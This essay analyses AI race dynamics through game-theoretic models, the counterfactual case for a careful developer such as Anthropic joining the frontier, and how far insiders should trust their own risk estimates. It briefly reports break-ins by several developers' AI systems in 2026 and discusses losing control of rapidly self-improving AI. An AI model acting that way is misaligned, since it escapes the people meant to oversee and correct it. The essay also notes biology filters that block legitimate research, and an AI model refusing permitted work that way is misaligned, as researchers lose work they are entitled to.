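In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and a number called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77 per cent if it is 6, and almost always if it is very high.

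Hostility still makes the race more dangerous, and knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing one's own capability. But the danger of knowing a rival's position now depends on how close the two states turn out to be. Both can relax if they find they are far apart, but both cut corners if they find they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6. More decisive races are also usually more dangerous in themselves, because a small cut in safety then greatly improves a state's odds of winning.

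It is hard to tell how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But first place on the main scorecards changed several times in the autumn of 2026, so a small lead doesn't seem very decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. That assumption looks doubtful for AI, given the break-ins by four developers' systems in 2026. When the loser's precautions also matter, both sides take fewer, because each side's caution slows only itself but makes both safer. If both sides' precautions matter equally, and the sides are fully hostile and don't know their capabilities, this can halve the level of safety each chooses.

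The size of the gap between competitors may also affect the risks they take. In *Racing to the precipice*, a wide and publicly known gap lowers the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy technologies that they have not yet learned to make safe, a state that is behind also holds off until it catches up, if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high. There is also a little behavioural evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A stylised game is only weak evidence about companies or governments, but the result agrees with the models.

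*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies speed instead of precautions. In its model, three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4 per cent.

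The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan adjusts the companies' eagerness to win until the model reproduces the assumed speed, so these numbers are not forecasts. The model is more useful for separating the two reasons companies race: each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others, and each wants the prize for coming first. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the extra risk to the prize, or 44 per cent if the starting figure for catastrophe is 25 per cent instead of 75. If the companies go on racing, requiring each to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of a twentieth, reduces the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent.

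Adding companies also raises the total risk in Gan's calibrated cases, even when each one slows down somewhat. But Gan finds that if every company published its technical discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead by hurrying. Merely knowing that a rival is close, without having its discoveries, gives a company a reason to hurry. Real companies are far from immediate and full publication, since they publish late and keep a lot back.

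The models' results are therefore most consistent on the effect of hostility between rivals, and largely consistent on that of the number of rivals. The effect of information depends on how much luck matters and on what the rivals learn. But none of the models shows that competitors must race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), where two firms can keep adjusting their speed, racing and joint restraint can both be stable if the danger is moderate.

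### The case for racing between states

All these models assume a prize for coming first. Frontier companies do compete for one, but so far it has consisted of customers, investment and a few weeks at the top of a scorecard. Governments may be competing for much more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for a national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. It has four premises:

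- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough power to dominate the world.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- A rival is already racing, or probably will.

Supporters add that safety research needs powerful models to study, so slowing down would delay safety as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it. Much safety research consists of testing for danger, which is of little use to a country that would lose too much by stopping when a test goes badly. Some remedies are political, such as legislation and agreements between governments, and faster AI development does little to speed these up.

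They then express the dispute as payoffs for one of two countries, and revise them as their argument proceeds.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

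In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer that neither raced. The first objection makes a race look worse, but racing is still the better choice in either case. With the second objection added, a country still loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains by racing if its rival races. A country has a reason to hold back only in the last row, and only if its rival is likely to do the same. So the argument against racing depends heavily on the claim that mutual restraint is better than winning.

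### Does the winner take all?

The second premise makes AI a race in the strict sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough. Very advanced AI might overwhelm a country with today's systems but not one that is a generation behind. A large lead is also hard to keep. They estimate that AI companies' security is at level 2 or 3 on a scale where level 5 means withstanding a major operation by a well-resourced state, so a rival could steal a leading model. It could also train its own model on the leader's outputs or, if it feared defeat, sabotage or bomb a data centre.

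The best counterargument is that AI might soon improve itself so quickly that a lead of a few months becomes enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that developers would be more likely to lose control of AI that improved so fast, and that if they did, no country would dominate. Their reply is a good reason not to count on victory, but it doesn't rule out a dominant winner, and a government could reasonably worry about even a modest chance of one.

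### Is losing worse than a disaster?

The third premise concerns what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (e). Suppose a state thinks its rival has a 90 per cent chance of building AI safely. If it values the rival's success at half its own (e = 0.5), it should prefer losing to winning with more than a 55 per cent risk of disaster. If it values the rival's success at 90 per cent of its own (e = 0.1), the limit is 19 per cent. If it places no value on the rival's success (e = 1), it should accept almost any risk, because it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

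Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, fear that governments will reason as though enmity were very high. They cite Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. Rendall and colleagues agree that it is reasonable to fear lasting totalitarian rule. But they point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, and that if humans lose control of superintelligence, the winning country may be destroyed too.

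The race could also lead to war before anyone wins it. AI might help one side find the other's nuclear submarines, or the other side might merely believe that it could. Either would make both sides quicker to fire in a crisis. A state that expected to lose the race might also attack first. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war between nuclear powers is unlikely over technology that still looks harmless, but more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. A country that races therefore risks war and loss of control as well as defeat, but people who argue for racing tend to consider only the risk of defeat.

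### Is the rival racing?

For the United States, the rival is China. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that nearly all claims that China is racing to superintelligence come from American sources. The American government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China.

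A supporter of racing can reply that a real rival's intentions cannot be known. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a secret programme from no programme, and a government that waits for proof may get it too late. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they say that China isn't obviously trying to win "at any rate in public".

The history of weapons shows why this reply is both persuasive and dangerous. The United States built the atomic bomb without knowing how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein as later saying that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental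 missiles and the Soviets had 4. By 1965 the Americans had more than a thousand. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they aren't evidence of how often such fears are mistaken, but they do show that governments can race hard against a rival that is well behind.

Uncertainty can also keep a race going when nobody wants one. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would each prefer to stop if and only if their rivals did. If they can't monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give up first.

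Governments that can't be sure of a rival's intentions might monitor its capabilities instead. Training frontier AI still takes huge data centres, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think are relatively easy to monitor. Rendall and colleagues are less hopeful about judging the balance of power, because AI is harder to count than missiles and tests of its abilities are often wrong. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' analysis, accurate knowledge of capabilities would help only if the race were not too decisive.

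A country that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race, so it may bring about the race it feared. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, but they deny that any rival is. But a rival may still be likely to race. With the payoffs in the last row of their table, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival races is below two-thirds. If mutual restraint is worth 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold drops to one-third. They intend only the order of their numbers to be taken seriously, and both values rank mutual restraint above winning. A government that accepted their whole argument could therefore still conclude that it should race, if it thought its rival was likely enough to do so.

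## Is "better us than someone less careful" a sound reason to go ahead?

Developers have their own version of the argument for racing. A developer that uses the counterfactual argument defends an act on the ground that, without it, someone else would do the same thing with worse results. For a company that considers itself careful, the argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI whether or not we take part.
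2. We are more careful than whoever would take our place.
3. Having us in front changes the outcome.
4. Our taking part does not speed up the field by more than it helps.

Van Belle (2026) makes an academic version of this argument in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*. He argues that well-funded actors with doubtful aims are already pursuing AGI and will continue more or less unhindered, so developers with better intentions shouldn't hold back too much. He compares these developers to the American scientists who built the atomic bomb. The comparison is awkward for his argument because the German rival those scientists feared never built one. A developer today could likewise have good reasons to believe that someone else is about to reach AGI and still be wrong.

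### The break-even point

Let r₁ be the risk of catastrophe if a rival leads and r₂ the risk if the careful developer leads. If taking part raises the careful developer's chance of leading by q, this change in who leads lowers the risk by q(r₁ − r₂). Taking part therefore reduces the overall risk only if q(r₁ − r₂) is greater than the risk the developer adds by speeding everyone up.

In a made-up example, a developer that takes part has a one-in-four chance of leading (q = 0.25). The risk is 20 per cent if a rival leads (r₁) and 12 per cent if the developer leads (r₂). If the developer stays out, a rival is sure to lead, so the risk is 20 per cent. If it takes part, the overall risk is 18 per cent (0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 20). Taking part therefore lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, and 2 points of added risk from acceleration would cancel that gain. The gain is small, even though the developer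 is much safer than its rival, because the rival would still lead three times out of four.

Small mistakes about the other premises matter just as much. If the careful developer's true risk is 16 per cent instead of 12, the gain falls to 1 point. If there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody else would build dangerous AI, then staying out also means an 18 per cent risk, and the gain disappears. (This counts only the risk of catastrophe, and leaves out the benefits people would lose if nobody built the technology.)

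Gan's model of three racing companies allows a rough conversion from risk into time. At racing speed, each month the companies save adds 0.083 to the cumulative hazard, the running total of danger from which Gan calculates the chance of catastrophe. Each month saved therefore raises that chance by about 2 percentage points if it starts at Gan's figure of 75 per cent, or by about 1.3 points if it starts at 25 per cent and the danger shrinks in proportion. A developer that made the whole field finish this period a month and a half sooner would cancel the gain in the example.

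That is a large effect for one company to have. In the same model, all the companies would have to raise the share of their computing power spent on capability research from about 38 per cent to 50 to save that month and a half. Gan's scenario is not a forecast, but it suggests that the last premise could be true, though not obviously so.

### Why Anthropic exists

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 with a group who became Anthropic's other founders. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalls that they expected AI to keep improving as developers used more computing power and data, and thought somebody had to build it properly. OpenAI had claimed at its founding that it would do this, but the group felt its leaders weren't taking it seriously.

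In his November essay, Amodei says he has never thought of AI as having a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He and his co-founders believed they could realise the benefits and leave the world facing less risk than if Anthropic did not exist. This counterfactual argument also requires the premise that others will build AI anyway. According to Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said flatly in January that they would.

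Amodei describes the race to the top as Anthropic showing that responsible practices are possible and then using market pressure to spread them, not as rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He says that other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that its published risk analyses help society oversee the industry. He emphasizes hiring most. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

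On this account, Anthropic can do good even if a rival leads. Suppose that, in the example above, its influence lowers the risk under a rival's leadership from 20 per cent to 18. The rival still leads in three cases out of four, so this adds 1.5 percentage points to the total gain, raising it from 2 to 3.5.

Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension here". The race to the top works better for the company in the lead, because it has more influence over the others, but leading also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on the whole, despite the company's many mistakes.

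Amodei defended Anthropic's record at length in October, after the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed things the company had done that seemed to go against its mission. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the reply. Anthropic had its powerful Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to a limited set of partners, for defence, until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks and released them generally. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a large part of a several-month lead by waiting. The company also refuses to sell to businesses under Chinese control, and its filters against biological weapons are so strict that they block legitimate research and have become a joke among biologists.

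Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The choices are decent evidence that Anthropic is more careful than a company that cared only about revenue would be, but they don't show that anyone else became more careful. Amodei himself says competitors use the biology filters to promote their own more permissive models, which is a race to the bottom on the kind of safeguard the race to the top is supposed to spread.

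### Have rivals followed?

The clearest case began in September, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* both report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would do the same. Altman was replying to Amodei's essay and copied its first step, so this was unlikely to be a coincidence. But he promised to let others watch, not to slow down. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) made the same point about Anthropic's own commitment, before the company delayed any training.

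Amodei's favourite older example is the responsible scaling policy, in which Anthropic promised stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one, and he told CFR that the other companies followed within a few months. That order doesn't by itself show that Anthropic influenced them. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks may resemble Anthropic's partly because all three companies faced similar pressure from regulators.

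Publishing a method doesn't guarantee that others will use it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) judges Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model to follow a written set of principles, to be the company's most consequential contribution but also its "most underexploited". The only evidence on hiring is Amodei's own account. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care about it. A company could also become "interested" in a practice without adopting it.

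Dubach suspects that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a serious competitor for revenue and contracts. That would be a problem for the strategy, since Anthropic needs to be near the front to have influence. But Altman made his promise when Anthropic was already beating OpenAI commercially, so success hasn't ended its influence. There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic affects what its rivals promise, but much weaker evidence that it has made their systems safer. Safety policies didn't prevent the break-ins of 2026, some of which involved Anthropic's own models.

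### Has Anthropic sped up the race?

Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, the model that showed how much OpenAI could gain from scale. *Pathways to AGI* describes their departure as a transfer of that knowledge to a new company. Anthropic became another organisation able to train frontier models, and in Gan's model, every additional company gives the others more reason to hurry.

Dubach writes that five years after its founding, Anthropic was among the companies scaling up their models most aggressively. Calvin's list includes an in-house chip design team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, and heavy spending on using Claude to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and mostly came before his call for pacing. That may clear him of hypocrisy, but a company doing ordinary business on that scale still accelerates the field.

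On the other side, Anthropic didn't start the race, since it held back its first Claude model for about six months and ChatGPT came out first. Nobody can say how fast OpenAI and Google would have gone without Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic reacted to each other throughout, so we can't tell from either one's history what would have happened without the other. For that reason, the years since Amodei left OpenAI are not a very good test of two ways of building AI, though he has called them almost "a side-by-side experiment".

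The best evidence that acceleration is very harmful may come from Amodei's own case for slowing down. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. If so, a company that brings those levels closer could greatly increase the risk. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, since the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. On that view, Anthropic's early contribution to the race did little harm, but the same contribution now does much more. The counterfactual argument for going ahead has therefore become harder to defend, unless Anthropic's influence over its rivals has grown to match.

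A careful leader might also make its rivals less careful, if real companies behave like the trailing players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. If the careful developer's presence raised the risk under a rival's leadership from 20 per cent to about 22.7 per cent, that would cancel the whole gain in the original example, even without any acceleration.

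### Every developer can say it

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that other leading companies say their purposes are much like Anthropic's. OpenAI, for example, says in its charter that it is concerned the last stage of AGI development will become a race that leaves too little time for safety. If five developers each believe they are more careful than the rest, most of them are overrating themselves. If they are equally careful, then r₁ and r₂ are the same, and each company that joins only speeds up the race.

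Successive groups can also make the same argument. OpenAI's founders promised to build AI carefully. Anthropic's founders concluded that OpenAI wasn't doing so and left to start another company. A group at Anthropic could one day conclude the same about Anthropic, just as sincerely, and leave to start one more competitor.

Self-interest makes it hard to take a developer's word for any of this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarks that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about and preparing to sell shares. In Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, his own summary of that article, he adds that Amodei was very concerned about the dangers but not concerned enough to delay the sale. Karpf concludes that Amodei's moral concerns and his interests cannot be aligned. That goes too far, since a profitable conclusion can still be true, and some of Anthropic's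 choices did cost it money. But nearly all the evidence for the premises comes from people who gain if others accept them. (How much this distorts insiders' own judgement is a question for the next section.)

### No obvious place to stop

The break-even condition depends only on the difference between two risks, so under this argument no level of risk is too high as long as somebody else would be worse. A developer with a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, against a rival's 20, has the same case for going ahead as one with an 82 per cent chance, against a rival's 90. Most people would think the second developer should do everything it could to stop the race instead of taking part in it.

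Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". But he doesn't say how large a risk would count as unsafe, or who besides Anthropic's leaders would decide.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives a fuller answer, which a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would not stop at any particular level of capability. He would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and there were concrete signs that it meant to. If the AI's goals were unclear, he would ask what stopping could achieve. Announcing that Anthropic's own system was unsafe might persuade governments and other companies to act, or they might dismiss the warning and carry on.

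This is a sensible way to think about consequences, but it has the uncomfortable result that the most reckless company in the field would in effect set the standard for the most careful one. The less Anthropic's rivals care about safety, the less a pause can achieve, and so the more risk Anthropic could justify taking.

### Running two races at once

In his reply to the November essay, Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he thinks Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if good engineering and moderate caution would also be enough for superintelligence, which Amodei asserts without argument. If even the best practice falls far short, drawing others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety is a bad bargain. If the careful developer's risk in the example were 19 per cent and a rival's 20, taking part would reduce the overall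 risk by a quarter of a percentage point, and about a week of acceleration would cancel that gain.

Mowshowitz also points to a footnote where Amodei admits that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could stay close behind the leader, keep much of its influence and do less to push the frontier forward. Calvin's list includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. Amodei's better answer is that influence is far greater at the frontier, which he says he has learned repeatedly. Anthropic's case for trying to lead rather than just keep up depends on how much greater that influence is, and neither he nor Mowshowitz quantifies it.

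### The best defence

In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky gave the strongest defence of taking part in AI development. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife co-founded it. He thinks that humanity is handling AI about as badly as it could, and that the world should move much more slowly.

Many people think joining an AI company is wrong because they see the race as something like littering, where everyone would be better off if everyone refrained. Karnofsky agrees that in such cases people should do what they would want others to do, but he thinks AI is different because too many of the players don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks and others may not mind them. If Anthropic dropped out, these players would be delighted to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. If everyone who shared his worries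 stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow slightly but the world would be worse off overall.

He therefore grants that careful people speed things up, but claims that they do so only a little and that the rest of their influence is worth more. A frontier company can develop safety measures cheap enough for indifferent competitors to adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and learn what advanced systems can do. He compares this with campaigns for farm animals. Open Philanthropy's grantees got many companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and he thinks perhaps half or more kept the promise, whereas legislation would have been far harder to win. He thinks people who work this way have to accept that they are improving a bad situation without making it good.

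Some later events support Karnofsky. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, after Amodei had called for a slower pace. But Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all expressed support for that call. If they meant it, more of the players would like to slow down than Karnofsky supposed, and the race is more like littering after all. Gan's model also finds that when one company slows down on its own, its rivals slow down too, though by less. Gan warns that this result depends on how the prize works.

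Carlsmith shows that someone can accept Karnofsky's conclusion without approving of the race. He took a job at Anthropic while believing that this kind of technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that no company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race.

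His position is consistent, because founding a company, working for it and starting its next training run are separate decisions. Nobody can now undo whatever acceleration Anthropic's founding caused, so an engineer deciding whether to join only has to consider what they would add. The company's leaders have to ask the question again for each new system, because a good answer in 2021 may no longer hold in 2026.

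### Making the argument testable

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a developer had stayed out, but the developer could still test each premise. To test whether others would build the same thing anyway, it could publish dated forecasts of when rivals will match a capability it is holding back. If it predicted three months and they took nine, it would have overestimated how replaceable it was. It would take a long record of such forecasts to show whether the developer tends to exaggerate its rivals' progress.

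A developer can show that it is more careful than its competitors only if the same outsiders examine them all, with similar access and the right to publish unfavourable results. Anthropic has promised its evaluators that right, and a comparison would be possible if OpenAI kept its own promise. Scoring written policies isn't enough, because a company can score well on paper and still run dangerous systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, gave Anthropic 90 per cent for its commitments to share information with governments and other companies, and 50 per cent for reporting how it governs itself. Amodei offers bank supervisors as a model for embedded evaluators, but Karpf says such supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators without that backing could find that a developer wasn't especially careful,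 but they couldn't make it change.

A developer that argues it can start a race to the top should also make predictions. It could name the practices it expects rivals to adopt and by when, then report the failures along with the successes. It should disclose how much computing power it uses to make AI more capable and when its unreleased models surpass the best public ones. Otherwise outsiders will see its good influence, which it has an incentive to publicise, but not how much it is advancing AI capabilities.

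The hardest commitment is a limit on the total risk. The developer would have to say how dangerous a system must be for it to refuse to build one, and give the decision to somebody who doesn't profit from carrying on. The limit would have to hold even if a worse rival were about to build the same system, because otherwise the developer could still use the counterfactual argument to go ahead. Anthropic dropped a promise of roughly this kind in 2026, and Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may well be useful if Anthropic's judgement is as good as it hopes, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a developer would ever stop.

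## How far should insiders trust their own judgement?

A developer that wants to keep its flexibility is asking others to rely on its judgement. But intelligent people who have studied the risks of advanced AI for years disagree enormously about those risks, which means many of these people must be badly wrong. Since the early 2000s, philosophers have debated how people should respond to this kind of disagreement. Some think you should give an equally well-placed person's opinion as much weight as your own, while others think you may stand by your own reading of the evidence.

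### When equally informed people disagree

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) retells the standard example, which is David Christensen's. Some friends split a restaurant bill, and two of them, equally good at arithmetic and equally sober, work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should be about as confident in the other's answer as in their own.

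Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this as the equal weight view. He counts someone as your peer if, before thinking a question through, you would expect the two of you to be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed about it. In his main argument, two peers judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident that she was right whenever they disagreed. After enough races, she could conclude that she was the better judge, although she had learned only that they disagreed. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks she should be 50 per cent confident each time.

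Elga argues that this does not rule out firm opinions on controversial questions, because people seldom regard their opponents on such questions as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and much else. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she has no reason to expect Beth to be right about abortion. If they disagree deeply enough, Ann has no neutral standpoint from which to rate Beth's judgement.

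Elga accepts that this reply has a drawback, because in practice people will defer most to those who already agree with them. AI insiders and their critics disagree about a similar cluster of questions, such as how soon AI will surpass humans and how hard it will be to control. An insider could therefore follow Elga's advice exactly and still ignore most critics.

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the equal weight view. Suppose two people have the same evidence, and one thinks a hypothesis is 80 per cent likely while the other thinks it is 20 per cent likely. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50, even if the evidence supports 20. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly should move as far as the one who misread it. He also imagines two people who put a hypothesis at 70 and 90 per cent when their evidence supports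 only 30. The equal weight view counts it as reasonable for them to average their views and settle on 80.

Kelly's second case describes well what could go wrong inside a company whose staff all make the same mistake. But his view is hard to act on, because someone who has misread the evidence usually feels as sure as someone who has read it correctly. His view helps most when one side can point to an error the other can check, as with a restaurant bill. Predictions of catastrophe are much harder to check, so an insider who disagrees with capable critics should probably move a long way towards their view. Kelly himself suspects that most people are too confident about controversial matters.

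In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) concedes that a rule of always giving ground leads to incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself, so he exempts that question from his view.

### Averaging 2 per cent and 30 per cent

Suppose two equally good experts estimate the chance that a new system will cause a catastrophe. One says 2 per cent and the other says 30. The developer thinks the benefits would justify a risk of up to 10 per cent. It wants to give both experts equal weight, but could do so in several ways.

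The arithmetic mean is 16 per cent, so the developer should hold back. Another method is to average the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are about 0.020 for the first expert and 0.429 for the second. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.094, which corresponds to a risk of 8.6 per cent. By this method, the developer should go ahead.

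The table also shows what happens if a third expert joins and puts the risk at 0.1 per cent.

| Averaging rule | Two experts (2%, 30%) | Three experts (0.1%, 2%, 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16% | 10.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| Median | 16% | 2% |

The arithmetic mean is appropriate if only one expert understands the system and nobody can tell which. An even chance of a 2 per cent risk and a 30 per cent risk is a 16 per cent risk. The geometric mean makes more sense if both experts roughly understand the system and each has misjudged the odds by some factor.

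One technical advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the experts' estimates are updated on new evidence before or after they are averaged. Suppose the system fails a safety test that a dangerous system is three times as likely to fail as a safe one. If each expert updates on this result and the developer then takes the arithmetic mean, the estimated risk is 31 per cent. If the developer averages first and updates afterwards, it is 36 per cent. The geometric mean of odds gives 22 per cent either way. In *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, Wilson criticises Elga's framework for a similar dependence on the order of the steps.

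But a single very confident optimist can lower the geometric mean a lot, as the last column shows. That makes it a risky choice for a company that picks its own experts. Disputes about AI catastrophe are also often about how such systems will behave at all, which is closer to the case where one expert is right and the other is wrong. The arithmetic mean therefore seems the better default here. A developer should choose either rule before it sees the estimates.

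### When private information breaks the tie

Insiders can object that critics aren't their peers, because critics haven't seen the unreleased models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general version of this argument by Peter van Inwagen, that you may keep your view if you have evidence or insight the other person lacks. Richard Feldman answers that the other person has private evidence too. In his example, two people with equally good eyesight look out of a window, and one sees the dean in the courtyard while the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience, but both should become much less sure. Private evidence justifies keeping your view only if you have a special reason to think yours is better.

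Insiders often have reason to trust their own judgement about what their models can do. They have much less reason to trust it about how governments will react, what a rival is planning or how easily someone could turn a model's answers into a working weapon. A virologist or a power grid engineer may know more about whether a capability is dangerous than the people who discovered it.

Even when insiders do know more, other people can't easily use their conclusions. Suppose an insider and a critic both start by putting the risk at 5 per cent. Separate pieces of evidence then move the insider down to 2 per cent and the critic up to 30. Someone who had both pieces of evidence should put the risk at about 14 per cent. If the insider and the critic had both started at 10 per cent, that figure would be about 7 per cent. If both had started at 30 per cent and only the insider had learned anything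 since, it would be 2 per cent. The two final opinions are the same in all three cases, so nobody can work out the right estimate from them without knowing how each person reached theirs.

Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who know each other's final estimates and each other's rationality, cannot disagree, even if they never exchange evidence. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that real people may not start from the same assumptions, and that whatever makes it hard to share data can also make it hard to share honest estimates. For example, a company protecting a commercial secret may also have a reason to misstate its view of the risk.

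So insiders should usually share their information before they act on it. When publication would be dangerous, they can show it to a few outsiders in confidence, as Anthropic did with METR. Elga's account of deference suggests that if you trust someone's judgement but know something they don't, you should believe what they would believe if they knew it too. An insider can try to imagine what a careful critic would conclude from the internal data, but it is much better to show the critic the data and ask.

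Some of what insiders know is hard to put into words, such as the feel for a model's behaviour that they get from months of working with it. They can still use this knowledge to make predictions that outsiders can check. If the predictions keep coming true, outsiders have a reason to trust the insiders' feel for the model.

### Why insiders' judgement may be skewed

A frontier AI company's collective view of the risk can be biased even if its staff are honest and competent, because people who thought the technology too dangerous to build mostly went elsewhere. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent, and potential recruits' estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If everyone with an estimate above 10 per cent stays away, the average among those who join is 6 per cent. Polling more staff won't correct this, because the people with higher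 estimates aren't there. Each employee who becomes alarmed and resigns lowers the average further. The company could partly correct the bias by asking candidates who turned it down how large they thought the risk was.

Pay, status and equity may all push insiders towards sincerely believing that their company needn't stop. An employee whose shares would lose most of their value if it did stop has a strong motive to believe this. Colleagues admire people who get models to work, and after several years in the job, it is painful to conclude that the job was a mistake.

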